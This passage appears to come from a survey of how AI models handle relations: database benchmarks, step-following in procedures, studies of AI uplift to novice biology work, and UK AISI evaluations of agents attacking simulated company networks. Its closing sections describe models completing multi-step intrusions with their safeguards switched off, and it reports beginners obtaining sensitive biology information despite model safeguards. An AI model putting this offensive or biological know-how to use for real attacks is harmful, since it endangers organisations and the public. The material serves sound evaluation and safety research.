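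Turning by 30 degrees and then by 50 gives the same result as turning by 50 and then by 30, so rotations would give Ann's mother's father and her father's mother the same vector, although they are different people. TransE has the same problem because the order of its steps doesn't matter either. In both methods, following a relation from an entity also leads to only one point, so if Ann has two children, they must share a vector.

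According to Poole, two other researchers noticed in 2015 that a program could do reasonably well on the FB15k test data just by spotting relations that were equivalent or inverses of each other. They made a second version without the inverses. Poole considers both versions useful, because the difference between a program's scores on the two shows how well it recognises inverses. On the second version, a leading method had the right answer among its first ten guesses only 55.8% of the time.

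### RelBench

*Relational Deep Learning* (2023) proposed using relations to make predictions about entities instead of filling in missing links. A model for this purpose does not have to preserve every property of every relation. The RelBench benchmark tests such predictions on real databases. One task is to predict whether an Amazon customer will write no reviews in the next three months, and others concern a shop's sales or the outcome of a clinical trial. Models may use only records from before a cutoff date. This avoids the problem of having no false statements in the data, because a customer with no recorded review in those three months is a true negative. Poole counts RelBench among the first steps towards more realistic tests.

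*RelBench v2* (Gu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) expanded the benchmark from seven databases to eleven and added 23 tasks in which a model fills in a missing value, such as the shipping point for an order. On the seven yes-or-no tasks of this kind, a graph network averaged 70.5%, while LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, averaged about 50%. These scores are AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50%. LightGBM received only the table with the missing value, so the comparison shows that the linked tables contain useful information, but not that a graph network is needed to use it.

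### Models pretrained on many databases

An ordinary graph network needs separate training for each task. In *KumoRFM*, Fey, Kocijan and colleagues presented a model from the company Kumo AI meant to make predictions about any relational database without such training. Its successor, KumoRFM-2, learns in advance from many real and synthetic databases. For a new task, it receives up to 10,000 cases with known outcomes, such as customers who did or didn't leave, along with the rows linked to them. It then predicts new cases without changing its weights.

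*Relational Transformer* (Ranjan, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer that treats each cell of a database as a token. Some of its attention layers let a cell draw only on cells in the same column. Others let it draw on cells in its own row and in any rows that row points to, as an order points to a customer. A third kind lets it draw on rows that point to its own row. The model learns by predicting hidden cells.

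Tests by its makers suggest that the model relied mostly on an entity's own past. When they removed a customer's earlier outcomes from the input, the average score on yes-or-no tasks fell from 70.1% to 53.8%. Removing other customers' outcomes made no real difference. The model did better than a simple average of each entity's past outcomes, so it had learned more than that average. Even so, a good forecast of whether Ann will leave may depend little on her links with anyone else.

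The Relational Transformer ignores the names of linking columns, so if a product's row points to both a buyer and a seller in the same table of users, the model cannot tell which is which. A program that only counts words fails in the same way on "the dog bit the man", because it cannot tell who bit whom.

### Language models on the same databases

Ranjan and colleagues also gave the same records, written out as text, to Gemma 3, a Google language model with 27 billion weights. Gemma averaged 64.6% on ten yes-or-no tasks, compared with 69.7% for the Relational Transformer, which has 22 million weights and had not trained on those databases. Even averaging past outcomes scored 66.7%. Gemma did slightly better at predicting which Formula 1 drivers would finish in the top three, but it had probably seen similar racing data in training.

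A language model can use a database without reading it as text. RelAgent, from Huang and colleagues, has GPT-5.2 explore the database and write queries that compute useful columns, such as the number of recent orders. It tests the columns on past data, revises them, and fits a standard prediction model to the result. Huang and colleagues compared it with other methods on RelBench's 12 original yes-or-no tasks, taking most of the other scores from earlier papers:

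| Method | Trained for each task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM with one table | Yes | 63.7% |
| Language model reading text | No | 69.5% |
| Relational Transformer | No | 70.6% |
| Automatic column summaries (RDBLearn) | No | 75.5% |
| LightGBM with columns designed by a data scientist | Yes | 75.6% |
| Basic graph network (GraphSAGE) | Yes | 75.8% |
| Stronger graph network (RelGNN) | Yes | 78.1% |
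| RelAgent | Yes | 78.4% |
| KumoRFM-2 | No | 79.6% |

The makers of RelAgent and KumoRFM-2 tested their own systems. The data scientist's columns did about as well as the basic graph network, so most of the gain over a single table came from using the linked tables at all. RelAgent beat KumoRFM-2 on RelBench v2, by 87.3% to 85.9%, though RelAgent could train on all the available cases. When Huang and colleagues replaced the names of tables and columns with meaningless labels, RelAgent's score on the original tasks fell from 78.4% to 74.4%. GPT-5.2 therefore drew on what the names mean, but could find useful relations without them.

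Models with built-in relations may have a larger advantage when solved cases are scarce. In *RT-J*, Ranjan, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) tested a larger Relational Transformer against standard prediction models that used columns from Claude Opus 4.6 or from automatic summaries. On tasks that ask for a number, RT-J did better with 15 solved cases than any of the others with 225. On yes-or-no tasks, it led by 3.1 points with the fewest cases, but the best alternative caught up at the largest number tested.

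Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Relational Learning as World Modeling*, set a harder problem, which is to predict how an action will change a database. For example, speeding up one order may use the last item in stock and delay another order that the instruction never mentions. Their model, TabWM, has about 25 million weights. They compared it with Qwen3, a language model with 32 billion weights, after showing both 64 earlier actions and their effects. The score is 1 if a model predicts exactly the right changes:

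| Names in the database | TabWM | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless labels | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Readable names | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Readable names helped Qwen3 but not TabWM, which has no information about what words mean. The test favoured TabWM in one respect, because the same program generated both its training databases and the test databases.

### Building relations in or learning them

The main argument for building relations into a model is efficiency. A general model has to learn that the order of rows in a table doesn't matter, while this is built into the Relational Transformer. Gemma needed about 100,000 times as much computation per prediction as the Relational Transformer and still did worse. This matters to a shop that wants a forecast for each of its million customers, whose records wouldn't fit into a prompt anyway.

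The argument against this approach is that a designer has to decide in advance which relations a model can represent and which links it will follow. Such decisions caused TransE's problem with marriage and the Relational Transformer's problem with buyers and sellers. *OpenRFM* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, predicting the outcome of a clinical trial. The outcomes of related trials are six links away, so the Relational Transformer's limited input rarely includes them. The model scored 51.8%, close to guessing, while RDBLearn, which uses column summaries, scored 71.6%.

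Chen and colleagues had a language model add direct links between trials with the same sponsor, disease or treatment. This reduced the share of inputs without any earlier outcome from 74.3% to 1.7%. Their system combines a built-in relational model with such changes. It had a better average rank than RelAgent or KumoRFM-2 on 32 tasks, but this test was also run by the system's own makers.

Rankings of these systems change from one test to the next. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) introduced RelArena-α, a shared way of comparing them. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the system's makers, a method that flattens the database came first on RelArena-α, ahead of a Relational Transformer. In *Pretraining for Forecasting in Relational Databases*, Lin, Regalado Lozano and colleagues (2026) ranked that Relational Transformer first on six shopping tasks and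 an earlier version of the flattening method fourth. They warn that the benchmarks have only a few tasks per database, so it is hard to know how well any system would do on new questions.

The evidence against giving a language model the tables as text is more consistent, but it comes from models much weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model might do much better, though it would still have to read the records. RelAgent avoids this by having a language model choose the relations and the database compute them, which seems more practical. Each column comes from a readable query, so a person can also check which relations a prediction depends on.

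## Procedures: whether models follow and understand the order of steps

The relations that matter in a procedure are the dependencies between steps. A language model may be able to write out the steps in an acceptable order, carry out each step correctly, or identify which steps depend on which. Models often have one of these abilities without the others.

### A recipe with six valid orders

Here is a recipe for pasta with tomato sauce:

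1. Boil the water.
2. Cook the pasta in the water.
3. Chop the onion.
4. Cook the onion with tomatoes to make the sauce.
5. Mix the pasta with the sauce.

A diagram of the dependencies has an arrow from each step to any step that needs its result. One arrow runs from boiling the water to cooking the pasta, and another from chopping the onion to making the sauce. Two more run from cooking the pasta and making the sauce to mixing them. No arrow links the pasta steps to the sauce steps, so a cook can follow the order above or chop the onion, make the sauce, boil the water, cook the pasta, and then mix. Six of the 120 possible orders of the five steps are consistent with every arrow.

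A model that has only memorised the recipe may say that the onion has to wait for the pasta, just because the onion comes later in the text. A cook can also know which steps depend on which and still carry one out badly, for example by burning the onion. The recipe's relational complexity is low because no step involves more than a few things at once. A longer recipe is harder to carry out mainly because there are more chances to make a mistake.

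### Carrying out arithmetic procedures

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested execution alone by putting every step of the procedure in the prompt. They gave 15 open models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights, two numbers and between 5 and 95 steps of arithmetic. One of their examples starts with S1 = 8 and S2 = 7:

| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
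| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 15 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 4 | S6 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 + S5 | 8 |

The model sees the instructions but not the results, and has to return S7. The last step uses S5, which the model worked out two steps earlier. Panda and colleagues varied this distance, called the look-back, from one to seven steps.

Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95. GPT OSS 120B had the highest overall accuracy, at 60%, but it was one of six models whose accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures.

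Some of the difficulty was arithmetic. The models scored 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Multiplication could produce results as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and answers had to match to three decimal places. But even on problems where no value reached 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% with 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% with 85 or 95 steps.

For the ten models that usually wrote out their work, Panda and colleagues checked each step against the model's own earlier results, so that one error did not make every later step count as wrong. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step one. The first error was most often an arithmetic slip. Tracking errors, such as using the wrong earlier value, swapping two values or skipping a step, made up 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in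 the longest. On problems that mixed all four operations, these models' final accuracy also fell from 32.4% with a look-back of one to 22.1% with a look-back of seven.

Of the responses marked wrong on 95-step procedures, 43.1% gave no answer in the requested format. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for every intermediate step but also said that the output must contain only the answer. GPT OSS 120B showed its steps in only 15.5% of its outputs. The ten models in the step-by-step analysis have at most 30 billion weights, and the study included no commercial frontier models, so its percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. Any model that can run code could also use a short program to carry out the whole procedure.

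### How small errors add up

The arithmetic is the same as for listing species in REL's DNA task. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake completes n steps with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 95 steps | Steps until success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.005% | 7 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 38% | 69 |
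| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 91% | 693 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, emphasise that small gains in per-step accuracy can let a model complete much longer procedures. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the score on a short test, but it lets the model complete procedures about ten times as long with the same reliability.

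The average accuracy that Panda and colleagues measured fell much more slowly than the formula predicts. It was 63% on 5 steps, which corresponds to about 91% per step. At that rate it would be 0.02% on 95 steps, but it was 20%. Averaging over different models could explain this. If half the models had an accuracy of 99% per step and the other half 80%, the average would be 64% on 5 steps and 19% on 95. Some errors also don't change the answer. In the example above, a model can get step 4 wrong and still return the right answer, because nothing uses S6. Seven of the ten models did something like this on 12% to 20% of problems. The position of the first error fits the formula better. A constant error rate of 3.9% per step would put it after 89% of a 5-step procedure and 25% of a 95-step one, close to the measured 89% and 28%.

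Sinha and colleagues found a departure in the opposite direction. Their models received a list of words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. They had to add that word's number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns in a row right. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a chance above 50% of getting 68 in a row right.

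Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower on the 100th turn than on the first, so the length of the text explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, possibly because the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion weights handled the long text well, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. The errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

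Reasoning also made much longer runs possible. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. But the total is the same whatever order the numbers are added in, so this test measures reliability, not how well models handle dependencies between steps.

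The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors cluster on a few hard steps in long puzzles when the prompt includes the solution strategy. When steps differ in difficulty, the chance of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, and using the average accuracy for every step can overestimate it. For example, if 99 steps are certain to succeed and one has a 50% chance, the whole procedure succeeds half the time. The average accuracy is 99.5%, which would give 61% over 100 steps.

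Checking the work has the largest effect on a model's chance of completing a procedure. If a model with 90% accuracy per step notices each failure and retries it once, its accuracy rises to 99%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. In Panda and colleagues' study, models almost never corrected a wrong first answer. An agent that can test its results is more likely to complete long tasks, such as an attack on a company network.

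### Inferring a rule and applying it

A model might fail at a sequence because it has not worked out the rule, or because it has but cannot apply it. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rock, paper, scissors to distinguish these two causes. Some players chose their moves at random with fixed probabilities. Others followed a rule, such as copying the opponent's last move. After reading a record of the game, the model had to pick each player's strategy from a list and, in some experiments, continue the game for 1,000 rounds.

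All seven model configurations were worse at identifying players who followed a rule than players who did not, although for GPT-5 the difference could have been due to chance. Lengthening the record from 100 rounds to 1,000 did not help and often lowered accuracy. A standard statistical method identified every player at every length.

To test application, Wang and colleagues gave the models the true history and asked only for the next move, so earlier mistakes could not interfere:

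| Model | Games in which the model had named the right strategy | All games |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

GPT-5 mini could correctly report that a player copies the opponent's last move, but it still got the next move wrong 30% of the time. Stating a rule and applying it are different abilities, at least in weaker models.

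A model can also produce realistic proportions of moves in a game while ignoring who responds to whom. For example, a player who copies an opponent will, over time, play rock about as often as the opponent does. In 42% of the cases where a model named the wrong strategy, the proportions were still within two percentage points of the correct ones.

Rules that depended on the last two rounds were harder to follow than rules that depended on one. The reasoning version of DeepSeek still identified the players well, but its moves broke the rule more often. In another test with sequences of the letters A, B and C, most models failed when the next letter depended on the previous eight, even with the rule in the prompt. There are 6,561 possible sequences of eight such letters, so applying this rule takes much more work than copying a move. In the 1,000-round games, the stronger models got slightly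 worse early on and then held steady. Perhaps mistakes did not build up because each move depended only on the round before, whereas an error in a running total carries through to the end.

### Putting a procedure in order

Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepBench*, turned from arithmetic to everyday tasks. They took 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of instructions, on subjects from cakes to computers, and built five tests from each. They also asked models to write a whole plan from the title alone. Half the procedures have four steps or fewer. The results for three of the 12 models were:

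| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7% | 78.8% | 25.4% |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6% | 78.2% | 28.2% |
| Find a step that belongs to another procedure | 66.5% | 71.1% | 49.7% |
| Put shuffled steps in order | 63.0% | 58.7% | 38.0% |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | 77.0% | 64.1% |
| Write the whole plan | 92.1% | 84.5% | 11.2% |

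A smaller model trained to imitate GPT-5's judgements scored the last two tasks. It looked for errors serious enough to make a plan fail, and agreed with the majority of human judges on 82.5% of plans. Two of the plans, for example, read smoothly from step to step but would not work. One, for turning ordinary flour into cake flour, had the cook sift the flour repeatedly but left out the cornstarch. The other, for blurring the background of a video call, led the user to the right menu but then had them choose a replacement picture instead of the blur.

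Ordering was the hardest test for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did worse on longer procedures. The model recovered the exact order for 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. It usually came close, as a score for partial agreement with the original order fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. Gemini 3 Flash was better at finding the foreign step in longer procedures. It succeeded in 68.5% of four-step procedures and 80.3% of those with nine or more, perhaps because a longer procedure makes the intended task clearer.

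The ordering scores almost certainly understate what the models know, because only wikiHow's order counted as correct. A model that knew every dependency in the pasta recipe and picked one of the six valid orders at random would match the printed recipe 17% of the time. The printed order is also not always right. When Rahmani and colleagues had people check 200 of the procedures, a majority approved 81.5%. By contrast, the judge of whole plans accepted harmless changes of order and passed 92.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans.

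The high score for whole plans may partly reflect recitation, since wikiHow articles are popular and old enough for models to have trained on many of them. On 214 procedures published in 2026, the average score for whole plans was 16.2 points lower, after adjustment for subject and length. Scores for ordering fell by 8.3 points, while those for the two multiple-choice tests and the search for a foreign step fell by 1.4 points or less. This pattern is consistent with recitation, but the newer set is small and its shorter titles give models less information.

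### Asking about dependence directly

Sorting tasks don't test whether a model can tell a necessary order from a merely usual one. *ISO-Bench* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025) tests this by pairing each still picture from instructional videos on cooking, car maintenance and woodworking with two to four written steps from the same plan. The model must say whether the pictured step has to happen before the written ones or, in other questions, after them. For example, a cook has to coat chicken cutlets before frying them, but can put them in the oven before or after preparing the garnish.

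The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.62 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. People scored 0.98. When GPT-4o mini answered without explaining, it recognised 85% of the real dependencies but only 24% of the independent pairs, which is a common kind of failure. The pictured step did come earlier or later in the video, so a model that confuses "came later" with "had to come later" will mistake independent steps for dependent ones.

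Sadana and colleagues examined 100 wrong explanations from GPT-4o and o3. In 62, the model had missed a cause or a consequence. The other 38 came from misreading the picture, such as mistaking one step for another or treating an action in progress as complete. The low scores therefore reflect both weak reasoning about how steps depend on each other and weak vision. All ten models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may do much better at both.

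### Where models learn procedures

A model that solves a problem by following a procedure could have learned the procedure from examples with other numbers, while a model that recites the answer must have seen that answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this difference in the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line between two points.

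Removing a document from the training data and training the model again would show how much the document matters, but doing so for millions of documents would cost far too much. The researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's error in predicting the document, and ∇L(x) is how that error changes with each weight. Giving the document slightly more importance in training would shift the weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(x), where H accounts for how the weights jointly affect the total training error. ∇f is how each weight affects the probability of the model's answer. Multiplying this shift by ∇f estimates how much the document raised or lowered that probability. To check the method, Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a smaller set of fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell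 more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

They then ranked 5 million documents for each question and searched the 500 most influential for the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The data did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the researchers found them in lower-ranked documents. The influential documents more often showed a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included computer code or mathematics for calculating a slope, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even when the numbers changed, while the influential documents for factual questions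 mostly differed from one question to the next.

This is good evidence that the models had learned a reusable method for slopes. But the study covers only three kinds of simple mathematics and samples 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such easy problems. Learning a method from examples also doesn't show that a model knows which steps could be reordered.

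### Whether laboratory skill is a barrier to misuse

Models that have learned procedures from text can explain them to people, which worries researchers who study biological weapons. A common reassurance is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is learned through practice and hard to put into words. A recipe can say to knead dough until it is elastic, but a beginner may not know how elastic dough feels. If laboratory work is similar, a model that gives people facts and instructions removes only part of the barrier to making a weapon.

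Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reject this reassurance in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments overrate the importance of tacit knowledge, because people without formal training have carried out difficult and dangerous technical projects, and because much of what experts call tacit can be put into words. They judged that three models from 2024 could already describe a sensitive piece of laboratory work accurately. An accurate description shows that a model can recite a procedure, but not that a beginner could use the description to carry it out.

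In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model work with viruses. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

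Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. But the group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of that group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model fitted after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

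The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A complete project would be harder still, because errors compound.

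The results also do not clearly support the idea that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. In the task of growing living cells, 55% of the people without AI and 69% of those with it succeeded, although Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because it depends on careful handling and on judging the cells by eye. Cloning, which depends more on choosing the right materials, was much harder than expected, and the models often gave wrong information about it. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work conveys something that text does not.

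The results are very different when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities carried out the study. According to Scale AI, the participants had backgrounds in science or the humanities and worked on ten tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. On several tests, the beginners with AI did better than experts. About 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

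The two studies are consistent, because a model's answer can be most of the solution to a task on a computer, whereas a person in a laboratory has to recognise whether the answer is right and then act on it. Even on a computer, the models alone often did better than the beginners they were helping, so the beginners were not making full use of them. Similarly, participants in the laboratory trial who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells. If beginners struggle partly because they do not know what to ask or which advice to trust, models that prompt them with questions and check each step could help them more, even without more knowledge of biology. Hong and colleagues' trial used models from mid-2025, so its results cannot rule this out for newer ones.

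## Simulated company networks: attacks that depend on how machines are connected

A company's network can be open to attack even when an inspection of each machine finds nothing wrong. Each employee may have only the access their job requires, but an intruder who steals a receptionist's password may be able to use it to take over a colleague's account, and that account may have access to a server the receptionist can't reach. Inspecting the server alone can't show whether it is safe, because that depends on who has access to what across the whole network.

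### A path through four machines

Suppose that a company has four machines:

| Machine | Administrator | Who else logs on | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception PC | Ann | Bill | None |
| File server | Bill | Carla | None |
| Backup server | Carla | Dan | None |
| Research server | Dan | Nobody | None |

Assume that anyone with an administrator's account controls that person's machine, and that anyone who controls a machine can eventually take over the accounts of the people who log on to it. An intruder with Ann's password then controls the reception PC and, once Bill logs on, his account too. Bill's account leads to the file server, Carla's to the backup server and Dan's to the research server. We can draw this as a graph, with an arrow from each machine to any machine it opens up:

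reception PC → file server → backup server → research server

In security research, an attack graph is a diagram of the routes open to an intruder. The relation "directly opens up" is not transitive, like "parent of", since the reception PC does not directly open up the research server. The relation that matters to the company is "eventually leads to", which is transitive, like "ancestor of".

A list of each machine's faults does not show the path, because all four entries are "none". Adding the number of users would not help. If Bill instead of Dan logged on to the backup server, each machine's user count would stay the same, but the research server would be out of reach. The table does contain the path, but finding it requires matching names across rows. The number of possible arrows grows from 12 for four machines to 999,000 for 1,000 machines.

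John Lambert of Microsoft made this contrast in an April 2015 post on his blog *Defender Mindset*, titled *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. In his example, two paths lead from a server used by hundreds of people to one valuable machine. Every machine on either path needs as much protection as the valuable one, because an intruder who takes over any of them can continue to the target. Some links are missing from the company's records, such as one created when someone reuses a password in two separate parts of the network. But Lambert points out that defenders can have complete information about their own network, while attackers have to study it piece by piece.

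Ordinary software can easily find a path once it has the graph. Andy Robbins helped write a free program that does this, released a year after Lambert's post. In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, he says it finds in seconds paths that used to take days or weeks to find by hand. The harder part of an attack is discovering which links exist and using them.

### What models knew about security in 2025

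In April 2025, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, tested how much of a security expert's knowledge language models had. They divided 345 topics into facts to memorise, concepts to understand and procedures to practise. GPT-4 Turbo wrote multiple-choice questions on each topic, and people with security expertise checked them, leaving 11,050. A model got credit for a question only if it was right every time, wherever the correct option stood in the list. The results for GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models, and for the median model were:

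| Knowledge | Example | GPT-4o | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The meaning of a website's error codes | 94.9% | 91.1% |
| Conceptual | How an encrypted connection works | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Procedural | How to use a program that analyses network traffic | 81.8% | 71.9% |

The gap probably comes more from missing facts than from the order of steps. The models knew common commands well and did worst on specialised tools, which Wang and colleagues think are rare in training text. Reasoning did not help. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, scored 76.1% on procedures, compared with 81.4% for DeepSeek-V3. An agent that can read a tool's manual or test a command can make up for much of this missing knowledge. Multiple-choice questions cannot measure that ability, and they do not require a model to carry out a procedure.

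### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them carry out whole attacks in simulated networks. It originally used puzzles in which a model breaks into a single target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models and rarely include the monitoring that a real defender would use.

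One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. Its designers planted weaknesses that form a 32-step route from first access to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. The model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands and programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Its score is the number of steps it completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI told the models whether they had reached the final goal, but not how far they had got.

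In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Errors compound over that many steps, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

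Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Some evidence suggests that carrying out a long attack takes more than the skills for its individual parts. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short security tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, getting only as far as the older Opus 4.5. But AISI had few simulated networks to compare the models on, and it is unclear whether GLM-5.2 stalled because one step was too hard or because it lost track of its plan.

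### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which follows many standard defensive practices. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Office work, network management and research each have a separately administered part of the network. The designers did not plant an attack route. The models started without login details, and AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrator control over the research part.

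AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models reached the goal in every completed run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs are too few to show that it would always succeed, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

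The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, going beyond known methods. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier networks. It considers the results evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach this level is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

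Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with these models. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search through.

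A setup error also let the models reach internal systems directly from the start. AISI had designed the network so that an intruder would first have to take over machines at its edge. In the four-machine example, this error would be like starting with a connection to the file server, but without Bill's account. The models therefore had fewer links to work out than intended. According to Thesis9, the next version will separately test how models do from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

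### Whether the agents worked from a map

To succeed in Zero Energy, an agent has to track how access to one machine affects access to others. A stolen account is useful only if the agent knows whose it is and which machines accept it. This requires binding, as do the texts about who has the tea. Memory is unlikely to explain the success, because the network was new and had no planted route.

However, an agent may need less of a map of the network than the result suggests. In the four-machine example, an agent that tries everything within reach after each success will find the research server without representing the whole path. With no security team watching, a failed attempt wastes little more than time and tokens. If defenders locked the agent out after a few mistakes, it would have to work out which links were worth trying, so its success would be better evidence that it had a map.

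The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol may also come mostly from greater skill at individual break-ins. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. A model that gets better at individual break-ins will complete more chains of them, even if it is no better at seeing how they connect.

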